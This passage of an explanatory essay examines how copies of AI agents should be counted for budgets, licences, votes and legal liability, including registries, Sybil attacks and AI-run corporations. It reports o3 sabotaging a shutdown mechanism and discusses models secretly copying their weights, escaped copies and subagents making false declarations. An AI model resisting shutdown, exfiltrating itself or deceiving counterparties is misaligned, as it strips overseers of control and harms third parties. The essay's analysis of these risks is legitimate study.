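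#### When the registry checks

A system can apply the rule before any agent starts. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks the whole planned tree of agents and rejects a plan with excessive budgets before the first call to a model. But the check doesn't cover copies that an operator makes later, because they aren't in the plan.

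When an agent creates a helper, *AESP* takes the helper's limit out of the parent's remaining budget. The protocol also counts each of the helper's payments against the parent, a second check that would catch overspending even if someone had set the helper's limit wrongly. Requests to approve a payment always go to the human owner, so a parent can't approve its own helper's spending.

### When a payment's outcome is unknown

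Correct division at the fork isn't enough if the registry later returns money to the wrong balance. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which an agent may make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers, A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller waits, concludes that A has failed, and returns A's unused payment to the parent.
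4. B receives that payment and makes it.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The workers have now made three payments when they had permission for only two, even though every division of the budget followed the rule. Waiting longer wouldn't solve this, because the order might just be late.

Zhu and Wang therefore split the budget into six parts that must always add up to the amount issued:

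```
available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued
```

Money is in transit while it moves between two registries, reserved once the agent has decided on a payment, and uncertain from the moment the order may have gone out. If a94f orders a $600 payment and gets no reply, the company's budget has $300 available and $600 uncertain. The $600 becomes spent if the bank confirms the payment. It becomes available again only if the bank confirms that it never accepted the order and will reject it if it arrives later. If the bank can confirm neither, the company can write off the $600, which permanently bars agents from spending it even if the money is still in the company's account.

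Merging branches can also count the same money twice. If both copies report the same remaining $300 of the company's budget, an agent that merges their work and adds the two figures will count $600. Zhu and Wang allow a merged agent to combine only amounts that each branch held exclusively, and the registry has to empty the old balances in the same operation.

Their proofs assume that every payment goes through a gateway that enforces these rules, so a copy with its own bank login could ignore the registry. Zhu and Wang exhaustively checked small models and ran two database processes with deliberate crashes. Spending stayed within the budget, and the tests exposed an intentionally faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. The tests did not cover a system in commercial use.

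### Why copies can't safely share a balance offline

Suppose the two copies share a balance of $300 and lose contact with the registry and each other. Zhu and Wang prove that no software can guarantee both that either copy can still pay a $300 bill and that the two together never spend more than $300. The argument compares three situations:

- Only the first copy receives a bill. For the system to keep working, this copy has to pay.
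- Only the second copy receives a bill. By the same reasoning, this copy has to pay.
- Both receive a bill. Each copy has exactly the information it had when it was the only one with a bill, so both pay, and they spend $600.

Random choice doesn't help, because if each copy sometimes pays, both will sometimes pay. A supplier that checks a signed spending token offline has the same difficulty, since the token is equally valid the second time. The company has three ways to deal with this:

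| Option | Can a disconnected copy pay? | Can the copies overspend? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the registry each time | No | No | All payments stop if the registry fails |
| Divide the money beforehand | Yes, up to its own share | No | Money sits with copies that don't need it |
| Detect overspending later and penalise it | Yes | Yes, until someone compares the records | Losses, and disputes about who pays for them |

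Dividing the money beforehand works badly with many copies. If $900 is split equally among 100 forks, each gets $9 and none can buy the parts. Even with two copies, 03d8 can't pay a $400 bill if it has $300 and the other $600 sits unused with a94f. To move money between them, the copies have to contact the registry again.

Penalties have to exceed the amount overspent because suppliers won't catch every case. If they catch nine out of ten, the penalty for overspending by $600 must exceed about $667 to make it unprofitable on average. If an operator makes 100 forks that each overspend by $600 on the same afternoon, the penalties must total more than about $66,700, which the operator may not have. Penalties also don't deter mistakes, because a restored agent that has forgotten its first payment doesn't expect to be penalised for the second.

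For most companies, it seems best to give each copy a small allowance and check anything larger centrally. Late detection is acceptable where overuse does little harm, as with a download quota, where the owner can bill for the excess afterwards. A single-use approval can't be divided among copies, so the server has to record its use. When spent approvals reappeared in Zheng and colleagues' restored agents, the server rejected them because it had recorded their use.

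### Whether a licence covers a copy

Suppose the purchasing agent uses a price-comparison program under a licence for one user. After the fork, two copies run the program. Whether the company needs a second licence depends on what the vendor counts:

- A licence for a named user may cover both copies if they work for the same employee, but many vendors forbid shared logins, and their terms may have been written with people in mind.
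- A licence for one machine doesn't cover a second sandbox. Forking a sandbox also duplicates every program installed in it, so one call to E2B could create 100 unlicensed copies.
- A licence for a number of simultaneous users works like a quota. A licence server lends out ten places, for example, and refuses the eleventh copy until another one stops.
- If the vendor charges by use, the company may run any number of copies and pays for what they do.

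In each case the company would normally hold the licence, since agents generally can't hold legal rights. A copy that stays within the company can use the licence as long as it respects these limits. If the company sells 03d8 to another firm, the licence usually doesn't go with it, but the copy's files may still contain the program and any licensed data. The company would have to remove both before the sale or get the vendor's consent.

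European law prevents resale from multiplying the rights under some software licences. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice decided that the buyer of a permanent software licence may resell it but must make their own copy unusable when they do. The buyer also can't split a licence for many users and sell the places they don't need. The decision covers software bought outright, so it helps little with subscriptions.

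Arbel and colleagues expect that law will have to grant and deny permissions and licences to AI agents directly. If an authority tested 7c1e and gave it a permit to trade, both copies would be equally competent just after the fork, but they could develop differently. It would be reasonable to let each copy use the permit for a short time and then require a new test. If a94f is suspended for breaking the rules, the authority should at least examine 03d8, which has the same instructions and may have the same fault. Otherwise the company could replace each suspended copy with its twin.

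#### What a machine-readable licence can express

An agent that uses hundreds of data sources can't ask a lawyer about each one. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard since 2018, lets a rights holder write terms that software can read. A rule in ODRL permits, forbids or requires an action, and can name the parties and set conditions. In simplified form, a data supplier's terms could look like this:

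```
permission
  data         supplier's price database
  granted by   data supplier
  granted to   7c1e
  action       use
  conditions   at most 500 times, before 1 January 2027
  duty         pay $200
```

ODRL can also limit use to a purpose, a region or a particular device, and forbid the agent to pass the data on. But it has no standard term for "a copy of 7c1e". The supplier could grant the permission to a group and add each copy to it. Or it could define new vocabulary in an extension, which other people's software would have to support.

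The more serious gap is that ODRL describes a limit but doesn't track usage, so a registry has to add up what both copies use. ODRL also can't settle conditions that require judgement, such as whether a use is fair under copyright law.

#### Counting data across a family of agents

*FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway to company data that records how much data each task has exposed. A person has to approve the task, and has to approve again if the agent gives part of it to a helper. The helper's permissions can't be wider than the agent's, and its queries count toward the same total. If both ask for the same fact, the gateway counts it once. Adding helpers therefore doesn't increase how much data the agent and its helpers can see in total, and cancelling the original task blocks new queries from all of them.

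The count applies only within one approved task, so approving a second task for the same data can double the total exposure. To set a firm limit on what its agents learn about a customer, a company would have to count across all its tasks. This would be stricter than necessary for agents that never share what they learn, but copies of one agent can often share information.

### One vote each

Suppose 100 companies that use the same online marketplace vote on its rules through their agents, with one vote per agent. One company makes 100 copies of its agent and registers them all. It now controls 101 of the 200 votes, which is a majority. Even 99 copies would have been enough, giving it 100 of 199 votes.

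Free allowances have the same weakness. If a service offers each new account 1,000 free searches, the company and its 100 copies can claim 101,000.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one participant gains influence by appearing under many identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed it for peer-to-peer networks, where computers store each other's files without a central server. Such a network keeps each file on several computers in case one is faulty or hostile, but this doesn't help if one machine is posing as all of them.

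Douceur proved that without a central authority to certify identities, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Suppose each newcomer must solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. Someone with a hundred times as much computing power can register a hundred names in that minute. If newcomers can solve their puzzles at different times, even someone with an ordinary computer can register any number of names, one after another. The puzzles would work only if all participants had about the same resources and solved them simultaneously. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails, because an attacker's false identities can vouch for each other.

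Agents make such tests even weaker. A false name in the networks Douceur described had no separate computer behind it, but each copy of an agent can be a real process on its own rented machine, with its own key. Such a copy would pass any test that only checks whether something is running behind the name.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended certification or offered no solution. It also points out that Douceur gave no method for an authority to ensure that everyone gets only one identity. This is a problem for the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, because the open internet has no authority that everyone accepts, whereas a marketplace can choose one.

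#### Four ways to count

| Rule | Votes of the company with 100 copies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per lineage | 1 of 100 | Copies that disagree share a single vote |
| Shares divided on copying | 101 shares that add up to 1 of 100 | Each copy's share shrinks with every fork |
| At most five copies each | 6 of 105 | Useful copying stops too |
| One vote per human | 1 of 100, if one person is behind all the copies | Someone has to verify the humans |

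The first two rules differ only when copies disagree. Suppose 60 of the 101 agents favour a proposal and 41 oppose it. With one vote per lineage, the agents have to agree on how to cast it, and a majority decision would give the whole vote to the 60. With divided shares, 60/101 of a vote is cast for the proposal and 41/101 against. Shares follow the conservation rule exactly, so the registry can use the same procedure as for the $900. But after ten rounds in which every agent forks in two, each agent has less than a thousandth of a vote.

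Both rules need a complete record of descent. A fresh agent loaded from the configuration falls outside the recorded lineage, so it looks like a new voter, just as it avoids the lineage's debts. Lineage can also group agents too broadly. If a developer sells copies of one agent to a thousand unrelated firms, giving the whole lineage one vote would leave those firms to fight over how to use it.

A limit on copying reduces the advantage without removing it. If every company makes the full five copies, each again has one hundredth of the vote but has paid for five extra agents. The limit also applies to copies that only do ordinary work, unless the marketplace can tell them apart from copies made for the vote.

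The fourth rule counts people instead of agents. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing which one. An issuer checks each person once, perhaps using an official document, and gives them one credential. When the person or their agent registers with a service, the service receives a pseudonym that is always the same there and different everywhere else. The service can therefore reject a second registration but can't track the person across other services. This resembles Friedman and Resnick's proposal to give each person one free, irreplaceable name.

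However, people can sell or lend their credentials, and a firm with 1,000 employees could ask each of them for theirs. If two issuers serve the same marketplace and don't compare their lists, a person can get two credentials. The issuer can also exclude people, including those without the right documents. For votes between companies, the marketplace should check company registrations instead, since one person can own several companies.

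For agents that act on someone's behalf, counting the people or companies behind them seems the right default. The vote or free trial is meant for those principals, and using more agents doesn't entitle them to more votes or trials.

### Copies with interests of their own

That answer depends on the agents having no claims of their own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what would follow if some future AI systems did. It uses "digital mind" to mean a mind that runs on a computer and can fare well or badly. Because software can be copied quickly once the hardware exists, population changes that would take humans centuries could happen among digital minds within a fraction of a human lifetime.

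Copying can multiply welfare claims. Suppose a state pays the running costs, $10 a month, of any digital mind that can't support itself. If one mind and its copies keep copying themselves, there are 1,048,576 minds after twenty doublings. If each has a full claim, the monthly bill rises from $10 to about $10.5 million. Shulman and Bostrom observe that with unrestricted growth, claims for support could never be satisfied. They warn that ignoring digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively respecting them could be disastrous for humanity.

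The conservation rule would keep the bill at $10, but each mind would then receive about a thousandth of a cent a month, too little for any of them to run. This is the strongest reason to doubt that rights should be divided on copying. A copy didn't choose to be copied, and it begins to have experiences of its own at the fork. If it can suffer, its suffering matters whether or not an identical twin exists, just as human twins each have a full right to medical care.

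*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single mind that benefits more from resources than any human with a large number of minds whose claims add up. A registry has to distinguish these cases. A single mind with unusually strong needs might deserve a larger share, but it doesn't follow that a million ordinary copies deserve a million shares.

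Votes pose a slightly different problem, because each new vote reduces the influence of everyone else's. A forum discussion, *Ideas wanted*, asks what would happen to democracy if human minds could run as software and be copied. One participant replied that a vote for every copy would lead either to severe limits on legal copying or to a large majority of copies without a vote. Without such limits, whoever could afford the most computers would win elections. That is a good reason not to give each copy a full vote even if copies have interests, but those interests would then need some other protection.

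Some protections, such as a rule against cruelty, don't run out, so a million copies can have them as fully as one. The conflict is over scarce things, chiefly money, computing time and political influence.

For these, it may be better to apply the conservation rule before the copy exists. Anyone who wants to create a digital mind would first have to set aside enough to support it, or the registry would refuse the fork. A parent with $900 and a required reserve of $300 for each mind could then make at most two copies and keep $300 for itself. Each mind would have a full claim to support, and the claims together would not exceed what the parent had.

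This restricts reproduction, which a digital mind might value as much as people do, and it favours minds that are already rich. It also works only where the registry can prevent unapproved copies from starting. If someone makes a copy anyway, the copy still needs support and has done nothing wrong, so the penalty should fall on whoever made it.

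## Who answers in law: human owners, AI agents or a new legal entity

Registries and ledgers can help a court find out what happened, but the court still has to decide who pays. If one solvent company runs the purchasing agent and all its copies, the answer is simple. It is harder when an agent causes harm that its owner neither ordered nor could have foreseen, or when copies and hired agents from several makers worked on the same task. Arbel and colleagues argue that in such cases the law will have to impose duties and penalties on AI agents themselves, as well as on the people behind them. The law can't do this until someone decides what counts as one agent.

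### Why liability for humans might fall short

Thin identity links an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation. Without that link, nobody can be sued or prosecuted for the action. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, but a similar duty for AI agents would meet more resistance, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability and benefits if its actions are hard to trace. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

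But finding the human isn't always enough. Suppose a Walmart employee commits murder. Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the crime or if the firm could easily have prevented it. Often, though, the firm could not have known about the plan, while the employee knew and could have chosen not to carry it out. The law therefore punishes the employee too. Arbel and colleagues argue that the owners of AI agents are in Walmart's position, because owners don't know exactly which goals an agent has picked up from its training and instructions, and watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

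The next premise is that penalties can influence an agent. Agents already change their plans when a tool is slow or expensive, so an agent that needs money for its task should avoid actions that would lose it that money, even if it feels nothing. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. This is reasonable evidence that models take account of penalties they are told about, but an agent three days into a task may not consider the law at all.

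The last premise is that a penalty works only if it falls on the right unit. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets blamed whenever either does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. Now suppose both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty did, or transfer all her property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

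The same applies to the purchasing agent's copies, a94f and 03d8. If each cares only about its own list of orders, a fine on a94f won't deter 03d8. If both pursue the same goal, they can move the money to whichever copy the court isn't watching. Thick identity means identifying each AI agent as a distinct, lasting actor with coherent goals, so that penalties reach the actor they are meant to deter.

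### The case for holding only humans and firms liable

Many legal scholars reject the step from thin to thick identity. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the law does not regard AI agents as bearers of rights or responsibilities, so the main question is how to divide rights and duties among people. Maarten Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), adds that agents are still limited and constantly need to consult people, which weakens the case for treating them as persons. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that technical and commercial systems already constrain what agents can do, and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy the agents.

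Arbel and colleagues reply that Herbosch's point already feels dated. They cite measurements by the research group METR in which the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubled about every seven months, and more recently about every four.

The Walmart argument understates the value of strict liability, under which an owner pays for the harm an agent causes however careful the owner was. Arbel and colleagues object that this deters nothing if the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. But an owner who can't supervise an agent can still run fewer copies of it, choose a more reliable model or keep it away from risky work. Suppose each copy earns its owner $50 a month and causes an average of $80 in damage over the same period. An owner who has to pay for the damage loses $30 a month on each copy and will stop running the copies, even without understanding their decisions.

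Fining an agent also doesn't create new money for victims. The agent has only what its owner gave it or what it earned on the owner's behalf, so the owner largely pays the fine.

Holding the human owner liable fails if the owner is dead, bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find. Thick identity helps in these cases only if the agent itself controls something a court can take. For a purchasing agent with a known and solvent owner, strict liability and a reliable link to the owner seem to be enough. The case for penalties on agents becomes stronger the longer they run without supervision and the more money they control.

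### What counts as one agent

Anyone who wants to penalise agents has to count them first. Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles:

- **Swarms.** Copies that work on one task may share all their goals, some of them or none.
- **Cooperation between models.** Agents from rival developers can work together so closely that the maker's name is a poor guide to who is pursuing what.
- **Gradual replacement.** An operator can change an agent's weights, then its instructions, then its memory, until nothing of the original remains. Philosophers know this puzzle from the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank at sea.
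- **Short lives.** Some instances exist for one small job and others for years, so a rule that suits one kind may not suit the other.
- **Copying.** An operator can copy only part of an agent, so two copies can each inherit a different part of the original.
- **Hidden goals.** Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights. Two instances may behave alike for different reasons, or differently for the same reason.

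There are several candidates for the unit. Suppose 03d8, the second copy of the purchasing agent, defrauds a supplier:

| Unit | Who bears the penalty | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every agent on the same model, including those of strangers | Almost none of them took part |
| Instance | 03d8 alone | The operator can delete it and continue with a94f |
| Persona, the character that training and instructions give a model | Every agent with that character | Unrelated firms may run the same character |
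| Swarm | Every agent that worked on the task | A hired agent may have had other aims or known nothing |
| Shared goals | Every agent whose goals the fraud served | Nobody can observe the goals directly |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers favours a unit close to the instance. On this view, a user talks to the thread of one conversation, not to the weights or the hardware. The hardware is a bad candidate because one conversation may move between chips in several data centres.

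Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after an aspen grove in Utah that looks like thousands of trees but grows from a single root system. A forester can count the grove as many trees or as one, depending on the purpose. Kulveit warns against assuming that AI systems have human-like individuality, in which one body, one memory and one set of interests normally go together.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) considers a person who splits in two. Both successors would have the original's memories and character, but they could not both be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. Parfit concluded that continuity of memory and character is what matters, and that there may be no further fact about which successor is the original. If he is right, a court can't discover whether a94f or 03d8 is really the old purchasing agent, and can only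 apply a rule chosen for practical reasons.

Arbel and colleagues choose shared goals because their purpose is deterrence. An agent that only wants the parts to arrive may not care which copy orders them, in which case it forms one unit with its copies. An agent with what philosophers call an indexical goal wants to order the parts itself, so it competes with its copies because another copy's success doesn't count.

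In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The results fit that reading, but the change from "yourself" to "the machine" reduced resistance only in o3, and the effect of the only-copy warning was fairly small. A dramatic sentence in a prompt may also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to copies.

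The choice of unit already affects policy. For example, Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights can reassure a model only if the model behaves as though its weights are what must survive.

### A company that humans own and AI agents run

To avoid deciding which theory is correct, Arbel and colleagues propose that the law deal with an AI-run corporation, which they call the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it, and it could hold property, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was recorded in a public register.

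At the start, one AI manager receives a master key, which lets it commit the A-corp to anything the law permits. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents, much as the purchasing agent did for its three subagents. A national register would list each A-corp's owners, its public keys and what each permission covers. A supplier could then check within a fraction of a second whether an agent may place a $400 order. Under ordinary company law, the supplier may have to find out what a board told an employee in private.

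An agent's act counts as the A-corp's if, and only if, the agent signs it with the A-corp's credential. The A-corp can't later claim that a subagent exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise any agent below the level of the company. If the manager forks with the master key in its memory, both copies can bind the A-corp, and a court doesn't have to decide which is the original.

The rule is also harsh because, taken literally, it would bind an A-corp to anything a thief signs with a stolen key. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, by contrast, a company can still show that a signature wasn't its own act.

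Owners would have limited liability, so they would normally lose no more than they had invested. Arbel and colleagues support this because existing law can already hold owners liable in many cases where they could have prevented the harm, and because limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps instead of running anonymous agents. The researchers would accept stricter liability if experience showed a need for it.

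### Following a false declaration to the owner

Suppose the company's founder moves its purchasing into an A-corp with $30,000 in assets. The purchasing agent holds the master key and gives the freight subagent a token to book transport. The subagent declares a pallet of solvent as ordinary goods because ordinary freight is cheaper than dangerous freight. The solvent leaks and causes $50,000 in damage to the carrier's truck and cargo.

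1. The carrier checks the signature on the booking against the public register, which leads to the A-corp. Nobody has to find the instance that signed, and the operator may have deleted it by then.
2. The token leads back to the master key. This shows what the manager allowed and helps the carrier argue about supervision later.
3. The carrier sues the A-corp. The false declaration bears a valid signature, so the A-corp can't blame its subagent.
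4. The court awards $50,000. The A-corp pays the $30,000 it has, and its agents stop because it can no longer buy computing time.
5. The carrier finds the founder's name in the register. The founder may owe the remaining $20,000 if they ordered the lie, set the agents up negligently, mixed the A-corp's money with their own or gave it far too little capital for its business. Otherwise the carrier bears that loss.

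The trace starts from a signed booking, but many wrongs involve no signature. If the subagent had broken into the carrier's computers to lower the price, it would have had no reason to present a credential. Under the rule, the break-in would then not count as the A-corp's act, and investigators would have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as server logs. The same problem arises in Arbel and colleagues' example of the assistant whose helpers used a defence contractor's network. They suggest that investigators could look for the token that authorised a related purchase, but this works only if the agents bought something. Compulsory registration would help more with honest agents than with dishonest ones.

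### Would competition make A-corps coherent?

The ownership register establishes thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone designing it, because every agent needs resources, above all computing time, and would hold them through A-corps.

A manager with the master key has good reason to be careful about sharing it, since an agent with different goals could spend the A-corp's money on those goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance, which holds the key, might let the other research cars to the airport, watch what it does, and gradually widen its permissions. It could even employ an agent with quite different goals by letting that agent spend a small share of the computing budget as it likes. The manager would give full control only to agents whose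 goals it trusts.

Managers will misjudge some agents, and competition is meant to correct those mistakes. An A-corp whose agents work against each other wastes its money, runs out of computing time and stops. The surviving companies would act as though they had one set of goals, so a fine would influence them as it would a rational person.

Arbel and colleagues argue by analogy with human firms and offer no experiment or simulation of a market of A-corps. Their point about incentives seems plausible, since an agent that can lose money through its helpers' mistakes has a reason to supervise them. There are at least three reasons to doubt the rest.

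Copying makes bankruptcy less effective at weeding out bad managers. When an A-corp goes bankrupt, its manager's weights, instructions and checkpoints can survive, so the owner can load the same manager, with the same poor judgement about which agents to trust, into a new A-corp the next day. Arbel and colleagues expect users to learn which models make good managers, but bankruptcy alone doesn't ensure that they will.

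A coherent A-corp can still have reason to break the law. Suppose a fraud would bring in $100,000, which the A-corp could spend on its goals before anyone noticed. If it has $30,000 in other assets, a court can take at most $30,000 afterwards. A rational manager would commit the fraud even if certain to be caught. Liability deters an A-corp only if it has enough to lose, so the proposal depends on a minimum amount of capital or insurance that rises with the harm the company could do.

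The assets ultimately belong to the human owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who disagrees with the manager's goals might take all the money out as dividends and close the company. They suggest that a sensible owner might prefer to let a successful manager spend some of the profits on its own goals. But a manager that expects the owner to take the money has less reason to protect it.

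The proposal makes copying less attractive. A new copy has no money unless its A-corp gives it some, so each copy leaves less for the others, as under the conservation rule. If a model secretly copied its weights to an outside server, the copy would have no A-corp behind it. Arbel and colleagues compare such weights to DNA in a test tube, because they do nothing until someone runs them. Sellers of computing time would prefer an A-corp they could sue to an anonymous customer. This would hinder an escaped copy that tried to buy computing time, but not one that ran on stolen computers.

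### Other objections to A-corps

Arbel and colleagues say they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. Their proposal requires an agent to change course to avoid a fine, not to suffer from one. This answers the philosophical objection that the proposal treats software as if it were human, but it leaves open how reliably agents will respond to fines.

A more serious worry is that an AI could behave well for years while its A-corp grows rich, then use the money for something terrible. Arbel and colleagues respond that a dangerous agent would look for resources anyway, and that an A-corp's resources are at least visible and open to seizure. They add that an agent with a legal way to get richer has less to gain from breaking the law, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to resist one that threatened that trade. These are sensible points about small and repeated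 wrongs, but the safeguards offer little protection against a single catastrophic act, since a court can only confiscate assets afterwards. The other A-corps would also be a weak check if copies of the same agent ran many of them.

A-corps might also come to own much of the economy and leave humans with little influence. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps the profits from automation would still go to someone, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. Humans would keep the vote and could ban AI companies from sensitive industries. But wealthy A-corps might pay for lobbying, and this answer depends on democratic control surviving that.

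### One owner with many companies

In the twins example, Anna could protect her property by giving it to Betty. The founder in the freight example could do the same on a larger scale by dividing the purchasing business among fifty A-corps, keeping the profits in one and giving the risky work to the other forty-nine. If the company that shipped the solvent had only $600, the carrier would recover $600 instead of $30,000.

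New York's highest court dealt with a human version in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi had injured a pedestrian, and its owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would create an A-corp for every instance, because each one needs registration and capital. AT&T, for example, has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because AT&T has to pay lawyers and accountants, while an agent could do much of the paperwork for almost nothing. An owner also wouldn't need millions of companies, since fifty would be enough.

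Courts can counter this by "piercing the veil", which means holding the owner personally liable if the companies are a sham or a cover for fraud, and by reversing transfers meant to keep money from creditors. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quick to do both. The ownership register would help, because a victim could see that one person owns all fifty companies. Making A-corps with the same owner liable for each other's debts, or requiring insurance that covers the whole group, would be simpler still. Either rule would remove part of the limited liability that is supposed to attract owners.

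### What company law may already allow

A program may not need a new kind of company. Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law already lets software run one in practice:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member.
2. The operating agreement, which is the company's internal contract, says that the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
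3. The person leaves, and the company continues under the program's control.

The third step is doubtful because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time. The first two are much less unusual. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but an LLC needs no directors. Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws for organisations in which members make decisions partly through software on a blockchain.

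Lynn LoPucki regards the same possibility as a danger. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki warned that companies controlled by algorithms would be most useful for crime, and argued for a ban. Nobody can be imprisoned for running a criminal company that has no humans in charge. Countries and states also compete for company registrations, so if one bans such companies, their creators can register them somewhere more lenient and do business from there.

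Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that if software can already control companies through existing legal forms, a special form with named owners would make it easier to hold someone responsible. To deal with lenient jurisdictions, they suggest that a large country could refuse market access or computing time, which agents can't avoid needing, to any AI company that lacks a recognised registration. That could work for a company that needs American customers or data centres, but it would have much less effect on a fraudster with a few rented servers.

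LoPucki's warning is partly compatible with the A-corp, because a state could ban software-controlled companies that have no known human owner and permit those that have one. The ban would matter most for Bayern's third step, in which the last human leaves.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina is the first country whose government has proposed a national law for companies of this kind. At the end of May 2026 it sent the Senate a company law reform that includes the "automated company". According to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, such a company operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations. It would be liable with its own assets for any damage its systems cause. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that it would also have to declare its automation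 in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times* in June and described the new entities as "non-human corporations". The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

It was unclear from the start how much human involvement Argentina's bill would require in AI-run companies. Lawyers interviewed for CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* said in July that the bill would require a human administrator to oversee operations. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who concluded that the original text allowed boards made up of AI agents. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing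 party's senators, announced that they wanted to amend the bill to require that humans be responsible for the companies.

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel and his co-authors support the rule that the company pays for its agents' damage, but point out that a victim first has to know whose agents caused it. For them, the bill's main defect is that it has no registry of agents, no keys and no duty to disclose who ultimately owns the company. A word in the company's name doesn't help a supplier who received a fraudulent order from an unidentified copy. Arbel and his co-authors think Harari's objection has force against personhood without these safeguards, but that an A-corp with registration and revocable credentials would answer it.

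The government openly wants to attract foreign companies. In La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina* (2026), the ministry behind the bill named Ireland as its model. It said Irish economic output grew by 26% around 2015 after Apple moved the legal owner of its iPhone software there. The ministry also argued that an AI agent needs its own assets and limited liability before it can take real risks. This is close to what LoPucki feared, since a company could register in Argentina and cause damage elsewhere. A victim in Spain might have to sue in Buenos Aires, against a company with very little money. But the competition is still hypothetical. A government representative told CNA in July that no companies or investments were connected to the bill.

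The Senate looks unlikely to vote on the company reform before 2027. In August, Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported that the governing party had revived the committee debate despite criticism of the minister's proposals. Specialists then gave the committee conflicting opinions, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). The ordinary session was due to end on 30 November, and the government decides what Congress may discuss in extraordinary sessions (Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying*). Its list of eleven items for December does not include the company reform (Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*, 2026).

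### US states that bar AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's code has denied it since 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. All three laws also cover animals and natural features such as rivers, so their purpose was wider than AI.

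These laws would stop a court from treating the purchasing agent as a debtor. They would probably not stop an A-corp, because there the legal person is the company, and all three states have long recognized companies as legal persons. Likewise, in Argentina the automated company would hold the rights and debts, and the AI system would hold none. An opponent could reply that a company in which software makes every decision gives the software personhood under another name, and a court in Utah might have to rule on that argument.

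Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would address this gap by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. An A-corp could still formally exist under such a law, but a human would have to hold the master key.

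## Copies that nobody registered

Identifiers, ledgers, registries and company law all depend on records that someone has to create. An honest company registers its purchasing agent so that suppliers will trust the agent, while a fraudster who registers only makes it easier for the police to find him. The agents most likely to cause harm are therefore the least likely to be registered, which is the most serious objection to all of these designs.

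People can also infer something from a register about the agents missing from it. Suppose 1,000 agents trade on a marketplace and 20 of them are fraudulent, so a supplier faces a 2% risk of fraud with each agent. If 900 of the 980 honest agents register and none of the fraudulent ones do, the risk with an unregistered agent rises to 20%. The supplier then has good reason to refuse unregistered agents or ask them to pay in advance. But refusing them turns away 80 honest agents along with the 20 fraudulent ones.

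### Where unregistered copies come from

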